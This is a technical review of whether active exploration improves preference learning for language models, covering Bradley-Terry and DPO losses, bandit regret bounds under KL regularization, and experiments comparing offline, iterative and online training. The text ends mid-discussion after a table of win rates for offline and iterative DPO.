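# Does active exploration improve language-model preference learning? The experimental evidence

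## How language models learn from comparisons, and what counts as exploration

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. A developer samples two responses from the model, asks someone to pick the better one, and adjusts the model to make responses like it more likely. This usually comes after pretraining on large amounts of text and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

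Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. The common practice is to draw both answers at random from the model, so some comparisons pair near-identical answers and others repeat what earlier comparisons already settled. Active exploration uses earlier judgements to choose which answers to compare, so that each new judgement is more informative.

### From labels to a trained model

Each data point is a labelled pair, which consists of a prompt x, two responses, and one judgment of which response is better, called the label. The label can come from a person, but many experiments on exploration use a large reward model or an AI judge instead, because a single experiment may need tens of thousands of labels for each method tested.

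Raters make mistakes and differ from one another, so the standard approach treats a label as a random draw. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every response a hidden score r, its reward, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

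If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

Nobody observes r directly, so a network called a reward model estimates it. This network is often the language model itself with a new final layer that outputs one number. If y⁺ is the response that won and y⁻ the one that lost, training minimises −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the labelled pairs, which pushes winners' scores above losers'.

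The next step changes the language model, here called the policy: a rule π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response. Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, usually one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy, and it grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. Some penalty is necessary because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its labeled training data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found on four datasets that as the KL divergence grew, the policy's performance under a separate, trusted preference model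 first rose and then fell.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

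The prompt term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to about 0.626. Each step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the update is strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

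The basic argument for exploration is that both routes learn only from the responses that entered a pair. If the policy produces an excellent answer once in a million samples, a rater will almost never see it under random sampling, and training can make it more likely only by generalising from other pairs.

### The setting as a bandit problem

Theorists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull yields a payout and information about the machine. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options and observes only which one won. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context, which is information the learner sees before choosing. In the paper's example of web search, the context is the query and the options are rival rankings of documents.

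*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats language-model preference learning directly as a bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the two responses are the actions, and one noisy comparison is the only feedback. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that adding the KL term to this problem makes the optimal policy spread probability over many responses, whereas an ordinary bandit problem can have a single best action for each context.

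Liu and colleagues also distinguish two situations that call for different exploration. A company that collects comparisons from its live users has to show them good responses while the model learns, so it cares about the quality given up during learning, which bandit theory calls regret. If the company pays annotators instead, it can show them poor responses as long as the final model is good. Most experiments on language models study the second situation.

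Bradley-Terry scores rest on a strong assumption, that all the responses to a prompt can be put in a single order. Dudík and colleagues note that a population's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those majorities. Dudík and colleagues therefore define the goal as a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, which always exists. The language-model experiments mostly still use Bradley-Terry scores.

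### Ignorance and disagreement

Suppose a reward model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning. It may have seen too few labels on similar responses, in which case more labels will change the estimate. This uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic uncertainty. Or raters may be evenly split, in which case more labels will not change the estimate. This uncertainty from variation in raters' judgments is called aleatoric uncertainty. A selection rule that looks only for predictions near 50% cannot distinguish the two, and it may use many of its labels on questions of taste.

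One way to separate them is to use an ensemble, which is several reward models, or several small output networks on one shared language model, trained on the same labels from different starting weights. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) takes the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the ensemble's average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. If every member predicts 50%, they agree that the outcome is a coin toss, and the difference is 1 bit minus 1 bit, or zero. If half of them predict 95% and half 5%, the average is still 50%, but each member is nearly certain, so the difference is about 0.71 bits. A label on that pair would show which half was wrong. The measure is only an estimate, because members that share data and most of their weights can agree and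 all be mistaken.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this separation of ignorance from randomness on dice whose true randomness was known. A language model read descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and predicted how each would fall. Lail then showed it up to ten real rolls per die. With more rolls, the estimate of the model's ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's randomness stayed at about 0.86, close to the true value of 0.892.

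Lail's second test used disagreement among 100 annotators per item about how two sentences relate. Getting expert labels for the 10% of items with the highest epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, which is statistically no worse than choosing by epistemic uncertainty. Separating epistemic from total uncertainty is therefore useful, but at least on this data, counting labels gave nearly the same benefit.

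Disagreement is common in preference data. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters on which reasonable people differ, such as length, complexity or how to read a vague prompt. Standard reward models gave contested pairs reward gaps much like those of pairs on which the raters agreed, so a reward model's confidence is poor evidence that people agree.

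Simulated raters leave most of this out. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) draws each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, while in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues the response with the higher score always wins. Neither simulation includes groups of raters with different tastes, so neither can show how well a selection rule would work with such groups.

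### Offline, iterative and online training

Offline training uses pairs collected once, before training begins. Iterative training samples responses from the latest policy, labels a large batch of pairs, trains on them, and repeats this cycle a few times. Online training runs the same cycle with small batches, so nearly every pair is on-policy data, meaning responses from the current policy or a very recent version of it.

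In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the offline and online methods use the same loss function and prompts and differ only in the source of the responses. There is reason to expect different results because the policy changes during training. After a while, it stops making the mistakes in the original pairs and starts making others that the offline data don't cover.

"Online" has two meanings in this literature. Tang and colleagues sample fresh responses but judge them with a preference model trained on the original human comparisons, which adds no new human information. Liu and colleagues send every new pair to the labeller. Both designs test the value of fresh responses, but only the second, which collects new labels, can measure label efficiency, meaning how few labels a method needs to reach a given performance.

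### Passive and active exploration

Dwaracherla and colleagues define passive exploration as sampling one response from the language model, sampling again until a different one appears, and sending the two for labelling. Unlike passive exploration, active exploration uses earlier labels to choose which responses to send. Typically, the model generates a candidate pool of several responses to the prompt, and a rule picks a pair from the pool, such as the pair where the models in an ensemble disagree most about which response will be preferred.

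Active exploration does not require an estimate of uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues include a method called Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward model and is more likely to choose responses with high predicted reward. It counts as active because that reward model is trained on earlier labels. Raising the method's temperature setting weakens the preference for high-reward responses until the method becomes passive exploration again. Active exploration also does not require online training of the policy. In the same experiments, the language model stayed fixed and only the reward model was trained.

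The boundary between passive and active exploration is less clear. Online training with passive exploration already steers the data, because each update makes high-reward responses more likely to appear in the next random samples. Some exploration therefore happens without anyone designing it, and the case for active methods depends on their adding something beyond it.

### Separating fresh data from exploration

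Liu and colleagues treat online interaction and active exploration as separate properties of a training method. An experiment can measure the effect of each by comparing offline training, online training with passive exploration, and online training with active exploration. The gap between offline and passive online training measures the value of fresh data. The gap between passive and active online training measures the value of exploration, as long as both handle their data the same way otherwise.

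Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching some win rate takes 100,000 labels with offline training, 20,000 with online passive training and 10,000 with online active training. Fresh data reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of five, and exploration reduces it by a further factor of two. A developer who already trains online can expect only the twofold reduction. A paper that compared only offline training with online active training would report a tenfold gain, and readers could not tell whether exploration had contributed to it.

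In spring 2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported more than ten times the label efficiency of offline training. A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues, found active selection little better than random selection. These results do not contradict each other, because the tenfold figure combines the effects of fresh data and exploration, while the comparison with random selection holds the freshness of the data constant. They do not establish how much of the tenfold gain comes from exploration.

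## What bandit theory predicts about exploration

### Two aims that call for different pairs

Regret is the total value that a learner loses by not using the best policy from the start. If J(π) is the value of a policy, π* the best policy and π_t the policy in round t, the regret over T rounds is

Regret(T) = [J(π*) − J(π_1)] + [J(π*) − J(π_2)] + … + [J(π*) − J(π_T)]

J is the average reward in an ordinary bandit problem, but in preference learning it is usually the training objective, including the KL penalty. When comparisons come from live users, they see both responses in a pair, so *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) adds up the shortfalls of both.

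In best-arm identification, the learner uses its labels to choose one option and is judged only on that option's quality, so poor responses during learning don't count against it. For policies, theorists state the result as a sample complexity, the number of labels needed to bring the final policy's value within ε of the best possible. This objective suits a developer who pays annotators, while low regret matters to one who learns from live users.

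Suppose earlier labels show that response A has a reward of about 0.8, while response B, which the learner has hardly tried, could have any reward from 0 to 0.9 with equal probability. B has about one chance in nine of being better than A, and on average it is 0.35 worse. If poor responses during learning count against the learner, it should try B only when enough rounds remain for the possible gain to make up for the likely loss. If they don't count, the learner should keep comparing B with A for as long as the result could change its final choice.

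The two aims also lead to different behaviour late in training. Once a regret-minimising learner is confident that A is best, it compares A with itself, which adds no regret. That comparison provides no information, so a learner with paid annotators has no reason to make it. It might even compare two poor responses that differ in one feature, such as whether they cite sources, if learning the value of that feature would help it rank the good ones.

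### Optimism, Thompson sampling and the square-root rate

Optimism means treating each option as if it were as good as the data still allow. In the version that Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse, the learner adds a bonus to the average reward it has observed for each action:

bonus = sqrt(2 log(TK/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has tried the action, K is the number of actions, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling n halves the action's bonus. An action with a high total is either good, so choosing it loses little reward, or uncertain, so choosing it reduces the uncertainty.

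Thompson sampling explores through randomness. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that fit the labels so far, draws one function each round, and picks the action that is best under it. It therefore tries each action about as often as that action is likely to be the best. An ensemble of reward functions can approximate the distribution. Drawing twice gives two responses to compare, which is the idea behind double Thompson sampling.

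Both methods' regret grows with the square root of T, and no ordinary bandit algorithm can do better in the worst case. Telling apart two options whose rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² noisy observations, so a difference smaller than about 1/√T can't be detected reliably within T rounds. With a difference of about that size, a learner that picks the worse option every time loses about T × 1/√T = √T. With K options, the loss grows to about √(KT). The average loss per round falls as 1/√T, so coming within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, and halving the error takes four times as many.

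Feng and Fu prove a √T bound for Thompson sampling with comparisons. Their algorithm draws one response from the newest policy and the other from an older one, so it doesn't need two exploratory responses in each pair.

### How KL regularization changes the rates

The square-root rate applies to a learner that is looking for one best action. Preference learning with a KL penalty instead targets the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β). *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1, about 148 when β is 0.2, and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

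The optimal policy is therefore random and gives some probability to everything the reference policy can produce, so sampling from it alone provides some exploration.

Small errors in the reward model also do less harm than in an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.2. If the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1, the policy gives it a probability of 62%, and the objective falls by 0.0061. An error of 0.05 lowers the objective by 0.0016, about a quarter as much. In an ordinary bandit problem, an error of 0.1 can make the learner choose a response that is worse by nearly 0.1, and halving the error only halves the possible loss.

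With regularization, the loss in each round depends on the squared error, which falls roughly as 1/t after t observations, so the total loss over T rounds grows like log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. Coming within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/ε labels, so halving that gap takes twice as many.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved the 1/ε rate, along with a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve on it once ε is small. Earlier proofs had discarded the KL term and arrived at 1/ε². The algorithm in the 2024 paper has two stages. The learner labels pairs from the reference policy, fits a reward model and derives a policy from it. It then labels pairs from this new policy and refits the model on all the data. Up to logarithmic factors, the two stages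 need these numbers of labels:

- first stage: e^B × D² / β²
- second stage: e^B / (β × ε)

B is the largest possible reward. The factor e^B arises because a comparison between responses with very different rewards has an almost certain outcome, so it gives little information about the size of the gap. D measures coverage, meaning how large the reward model's error on any one response can be relative to its typical error on the reference policy's responses. The guarantee is useful only if D is moderate. Neither stage uses a bonus or an uncertainty estimate, so the result supports online training with passive exploration.

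Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by using optimism. They obtained regret proportional to d × log T / β, again leaving out some logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often the learner's predictions can still be wrong on new data, given the set of reward functions it considers possible. The proof assumes that the learner sees a numerical score for each response. Zhao, Ye and colleagues expect the result to carry over to comparisons but don't prove it.

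Ji and colleagues show that, for K separate actions and numerical rewards, regret grows as √(KT) until T reaches about K/β², and only then slows to the logarithmic rate. With 1,000 actions, the change comes at about 25,000 rounds if β is 0.2 and about 400,000 if β is 0.05. Their lower bounds on regret nearly match both rates, so a better algorithm could not avoid this delay.

They also ran optimism for a million rounds on bandits with four actions. Regret grew at the square-root rate without regularization, but its growth slowed over time when regularization was added, more clearly so when the regularization was stronger. Many language-model experiments use tens of thousands of labels, so they may well end before this slowdown begins, although a reward model that generalises across responses has far fewer than K separate problems to solve.

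### When greedy sampling is enough

If the optimal policy is random and so already explores, a learner may not need an exploration bonus. Wu and colleagues prove this for learning from comparisons. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a preference label, refits the reward model, and adopts the policy that would be optimal if the estimated rewards were correct. The regret of this method, which they call greedy sampling, grows only logarithmically. They also prove a 1/ε rate for offline data with good coverage.

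The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward function is among a finite set of candidates, and that the learner can compute the optimal policy exactly for any estimate. It counts regret only for the current policy's response, though a live user would also see the reference policy's response. Ordinary online training usually draws both responses from the current policy, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

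The size of the constant matters more, because the regret bound for greedy sampling contains the factor e^(2/β)/β, which is about 7 when β is 1, about 110,000 when β is 0.2, and about 5 × 10^18 when β is 0.05. A bound with a constant that large guarantees nothing at any realistic number of labels. The effect of β depends on the range of rewards, so values from different experiments are not directly comparable, but practical values are often small. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites best values of about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons.

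Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with six actions and randomly drawn contexts. Greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as optimism and ended with slightly higher regret. The simulation used β = 1, so the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 2.7. This setting favours greedy sampling, because no rare response can matter much.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, examined how the comparison changes with β. They proved a bound for greedy sampling that doesn't contain d at all, so it remains useful when the set of possible reward functions is very rich. Leaving out shared factors, the two bounds are:

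- greedy sampling: e^(2/β) × log T / β
- optimism: d / β, or √(dT) if that is smaller

At 10,000 rounds and a β of 1, greedy sampling has the better regret bound if d is above about 68. At a β of 0.2, its bound is about a million, but regret can't exceed 10,000 over that many rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, so only the bound for optimism can be informative. An algorithm can do much better than its upper bound, so these bounds suggest a crossover but don't prove one.

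Wang and colleagues found the crossover in a simulation with three contexts, three actions and numerical rewards. They varied β from 2 down to 0.0005 and ran each method for 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than optimism under strong and moderate regularization. Under very weak regularization, greedy sampling could stay stuck on inferior actions, and optimism did better. So a bonus can increase regret under strong regularization, because the learner spends rounds on uncertain actions that ordinary sampling would have covered.

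### When optimism chooses the wrong pairs

The positive results for optimism come mostly from problems with numerical rewards, where trying an action reveals its value. A comparison reveals only the difference in value between two actions, so it matters what an action is compared against. Li and Yan show that VPO, XPO and SELM, optimistic algorithms that add an exploration bonus to the training objective, get this choice wrong.

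VPO draws both responses in each pair from its current policy. Li and Yan construct a problem with one good response, G, which has a reward of 1, and two poor ones with a reward of 0. All three are equally likely at the start, so there is a 4 in 9 chance that the first pair leaves out G. The label then records only which poor response won. In their example, the optimistic estimate rates both poor responses far above G, which the label does not rule out. The policy now almost never produces G, so the next pair again contains the two poor responses, and its label provides no information about G.

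There is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best value for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the learner's upper bound on the reward. That is about 11,000 rounds if r_max/β is 10, and about 243 million if r_max/β is 20.

An obvious fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Li and Yan treat XPO and SELM as versions of this scheme, which fails when the reference policy mostly produces a very bad response. Two good candidates then beat that response nearly every time, so the labels can't be used to tell which of the two is better. The proof guarantees only a small loss, at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64, but the loss can last for more rounds the rarer the good responses are under the reference policy.

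Greedy sampling uses the same kind of pair, but its proof avoids this problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, even the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so the size of the reward gap can still be estimated from the labels.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measuring uncertainty relative to the previous policy. The responses used for comparison then improve as the policy does. For a bandit with no prompts, they prove regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is about T^0.55 when β is 0.2. This grows faster than √T, but the bound has no exponential constant. Their criticism therefore concerns how optimistic algorithms form pairs, and a poor experimental result from such an algorithm does not show that exploration itself is useless.

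### A good response with a probability of 1%

A small example shows how much exploration could gain. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response a probability of 0.01, its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative, and β is 0.2. The optimal policy multiplies the good response's weight by e^5, or about 148, and so gives it a probability of

(0.01 × 148.4) / (0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99) = 0.60

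If the alternatives have a reward of 0, finding this response is clearly worthwhile, because the reference policy scores 0.01 on the training objective and the optimal policy scores 0.18. The optimal policy still gives a worse response 40% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.4 per round in plain reward even though it has no regret under the regularized objective. This illustrates a warning from Ji and colleagues that low regularized regret need not mean low ordinary regret.

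A random pair from the reference policy contains the good response 2% of the time, so it first appears after about 50 labels on average. A pool of 16 candidates contains it 15% of the time. In the best case, where the selection rule always includes the good response in the pair when it is in the pool, it would first appear after about 7 labels. If the rule instead chose two responses from the pool at random, the pair would contain the good response only 2% of the time.

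The benefit of active exploration shrinks as training succeeds. Once the reward model has learned half of the good response's advantage, the policy gives that response a probability of 11%, and random pairs contain it much more often than before.

| Probability of the good response | Random pair contains it | Pool of 16 contains it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (reference policy) | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |
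| 11% (half of the advantage learned) | 21% | 84% | 4.1 |
| 60% (optimal policy) | 84% | over 99% | 1.2 |

Even after including the good response in a pair, the learner needs several labels to reliably identify it as better, because with a reward gap of 1 the good response still loses 27% of its comparisons.

Now suppose that the reference policy gives the good response a probability of one in a million. With a β of 0.2, the optimal policy would raise this only to about 0.00015, so finding the response would make little difference. With a β of 0.05, the optimal policy would raise it to 99.8%, and finding the response would be worth almost all the available reward. But a pool of 16 samples would contain it for only about one prompt in 62,500. Better selection among samples can't help when the response almost never appears in them. The learner would have to change how it generates responses,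 which is what exploration bonuses in the training objective are meant to do.

### Four predictions for language models

Online training should beat offline training by the widest margin when the reference policy covers good responses poorly. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that the number of labels needed offline is proportional to a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy. In the example above, the good response is 60 times as likely under the optimal policy as in data from the reference policy. If the data came from the optimal policy, this ratio would be 1.

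Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) report such a pattern in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*. Their method starts from offline comparisons and continues with online Thompson sampling, and the online phase mattered most when the optimal policy was far from the reference. That phase used numerical scores, which carry more information than comparisons, so fresh data may not explain the whole advantage. Researchers could test the prediction on language models by repeating the same comparison with starting models that differ in how often they produce good responses.

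Active exploration should beat passive exploration most when good responses are rare but still appear in the candidate pool. The gain should be larger early in training and on prompts that the model usually answers badly. If a model already gives good answers to most prompts, random pairs should work nearly as well as actively chosen ones, and a null result on such a model would be weak evidence about harder prompts.

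The best selection rule should depend on the aim. Rules that pair two promising responses, such as double Thompson sampling, suit a developer who must serve good responses during learning. If only the final model matters, a rule that picks the most informative comparison, such as infomax, should do better, even though it sometimes selects poor responses. If an experiment scores both the responses shown during training and the final policy, a different rule could do best on each.

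Under strong regularization, active exploration should help less, and an exploration bonus may even do harm. Testing this requires training the same model at several values of β, with rewards on a fixed scale, and measuring the gap between active and passive exploration at each value. The simulations that support this prediction use only a handful of actions and numerical rewards. In a language model, passive exploration could also do well at a small β if short training or a low learning rate keeps the policy from drifting as far as β permits.

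## Comparisons of offline, iterative and online training

A clean test of the effect of fresh data varies only the age of the policy that generates the responses. Few experiments do this, and the early ones changed several things at once.

### Early gains and the quality of the labeller

The best-known early results come from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. At each step they sampled two responses from the current policy, asked the much larger PaLM 2-L which was better, and made an ordinary DPO update. The offline version trained on existing human comparisons for the same prompts.

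Human raters preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, and called the rest ties. The split was 59% to 20% on prompts about helpfulness and 60% to 4% on prompts about harmlessness. The online model also won the summarisation comparisons with two other loss functions for training directly on preference pairs, by 65% to 4% with IPO and 71% to 2% with SLiC.

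The two versions had different labellers, though, which greatly affected the results. When Guo and colleagues replaced the online labeller with a model the same size as the policy, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO on summarisation fell from 82% to 36%, as judged by Gemini Pro. A mid-sized labeller gave 47%. Fresh responses with a weak labeller therefore lost to old responses with human labels. In another of their tests, which used helpfulness prompts and a larger policy, a small labeller did better, with the online model winning 59% of the time. These results support combining fresh responses with a good labeller, but they don't show how much each contributed.

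Many developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations written by one model, then train it further on feedback from another. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes the gain from the feedback step almost entirely to the use of a weaker model for the demonstrations than for the feedback.

Labeller quality also affects comparisons with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples from the current policy and scores the samples with a reward model. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reports that earlier studies found PPO about 1% better than offline DPO on average across benchmarks, but about 10% better with a "gold" reward model.

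In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a reproducible recipe for iterative DPO. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on public instructions, then ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the latest policy wrote several responses per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's responses with a fixed opponent's and adjusts the score for length. The model scored 10.2% with instruction fine-tuning alone, 22.5% with offline DPO and 31.3% with iterative DPO. The two DPO models scored nearly the same on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

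Fresh data is only one possible reason for the 8.8-point difference. The difference could also come from pairing the best and worst of several samples, which contrast more clearly than two random ones, or from the reward model, which was trained on a large mixture of public preference datasets.

### Fresh responses without new human information

Tang and colleagues removed the labeller problem by giving offline and online training the same information from simulated raters. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public datasets. In the offline runs, they trained a policy directly on these labels. In the online runs, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge new samples from the policy.

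Online training still generally had the higher win rate at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, by more on summarisation and helpfulness than on chat and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so better tuning of the online runs can't explain the difference.

They then tested possible explanations, beginning with coverage. An online run produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset holds, so they saved every pair from an online run and used them as offline data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same updates. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset. Most of the benefit therefore depended on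 the policy receiving each pair at about the time it was producing such responses. Light shuffling did no harm, so the timing did not have to be exact.

Offline training improved the starting model only slightly even when both responses in each pair came from a far better model. Tang and colleagues tested this with responses from the final policy of an online run. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. Widening the contrast between two responses that were both far from the starting model did not help.

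Skill at judging pairs did not explain the difference. When used as a classifier, an offline policy picked the winner in 60% to 70% of the original pairs. An online policy did no better than chance, even though it wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy on these pairs was almost unrelated to win rate.

Two further tests narrowed the finding. When the policy was trained to imitate the winning response, the difference between online and offline training disappeared on the chat data but remained on the other datasets. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. In the second test, the difference shrank slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, and on two of three tasks the larger policies did much better with the shuffled data. The order of the pairs may therefore matter less for large models than for the 770-million-parameter policy in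 the main experiments.

### How fresh pairs change what the policy learns

DPO trains on the relative probability of two responses, which leaves a lot undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. C is bad, but the offline data contain only comparisons of A with B, which A usually wins. A and B started out equal, so the loss now depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. It is the same for these two policies:

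- A 0.60, B 0.10, C 0.30
- A 0.12, B 0.02, C 0.86

The second policy is much worse, but more comparisons between A and B would never show that. If the model had a separate parameter for each response, training would barely change C's probability. But in a neural network the responses share parameters, so an update that makes B less likely can make C more likely.

Something like this happens in practice. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in the original dataset became less likely during training, most sharply in the offline runs. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with offline DPO and found that both winning and losing responses became less likely, while responses outside the data became more likely. With a 7-billion-parameter model and pairs whose responses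 differed more, the winning responses became more likely.

Online training corrects the error in the example because the more often a policy produces a bad response, the more often that response is compared with a better one and loses. Under the second policy, about 24% of random pairs compare C with A or B, and the labels nearly always favor the other response.

The answers in the pairs also improve as the policy does. Early in training, a pair may contain a coherent answer and a muddled one. Later, it may contain two coherent answers, one with a mistake.

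If the developer collects new labels as well as new responses, the reward model improves too. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate during training because the policy's responses moved away from those the preference model had learned from. New labels on current responses would supply comparisons where the model is now making mistakes. Tang and colleagues could not show this benefit because they kept the preference model fixed. Consistent with this explanation, Guo and colleagues found that online DPO with a fixed reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with labels directly from the large annotator.

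Tajwar and colleagues measured the separate effects of sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of losing responses. Offline DPO, which only lowers that probability, improved their models more than imitating the winning responses did. Sampling from the current policy improved them further, and DPO on fresh samples did best in the tests where the starting model rarely produced good responses.

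### When the starting model already produces good responses

Theory predicts that fresh data helps most when the reference policy rarely produces good responses. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with made-up rewards based on response length. In one task, the best response was as short as possible, which the starting model rarely produced. In another, it was close to the average length in the dataset, which the starting model produced often. They trained with PPO, updating on 64 samples at a time, and varied how many samples they drew from the policy at once, from 64 to 256. With 256, the last update on each batch used samples from a policy three updates old.

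Fresher samples gave faster learning and shorter responses in the first task and made no important difference in the second. In a third version, the researchers skewed the preference data towards short responses, so it no longer resembled the starting model's output, and the advantage of fresh samples grew. The same pattern appeared in a small bandit problem with known rewards. Offline DPO, online DPO and the other algorithms also performed about equally well when the starting model already favoured the best length.

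This agrees with the theory, although length is much simpler than helpfulness. On more realistic instructions, with a separate reward model standing in for human preferences, Tajwar and colleagues found that fresher samples improved two other online algorithms. That test didn't vary how often the starting model gave good answers, so the evidence for the prediction comes mainly from artificial tasks.

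### The reward model's share of the gain

Online training did better in Tang and colleagues' design even though it had no extra information about what raters want, which is puzzling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, looked for an explanation in the reward model. Offline DPO has to express preferences through the probabilities of many words, while a reward model only has to output a score.

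Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, which were labelled by a larger reward model. The trained reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the policy and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses. It was also less prone to memorising errors. When labels were flipped at random, the DPO policy could memorise them completely, whereas the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. A reward model can therefore filter noise out of the labels, even though it adds no information to them.

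To measure how much this matters, they gave offline DPO the reward model's probabilities as training targets, mixed with the original labels. The policy learned that a response was, say, 70% likely to win, but it still trained only on the old responses. The 2.8-billion-parameter models had these win rates, averaged over two sets of opposing responses:

| Training method | Average win rate | Training time |
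|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Offline DPO with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

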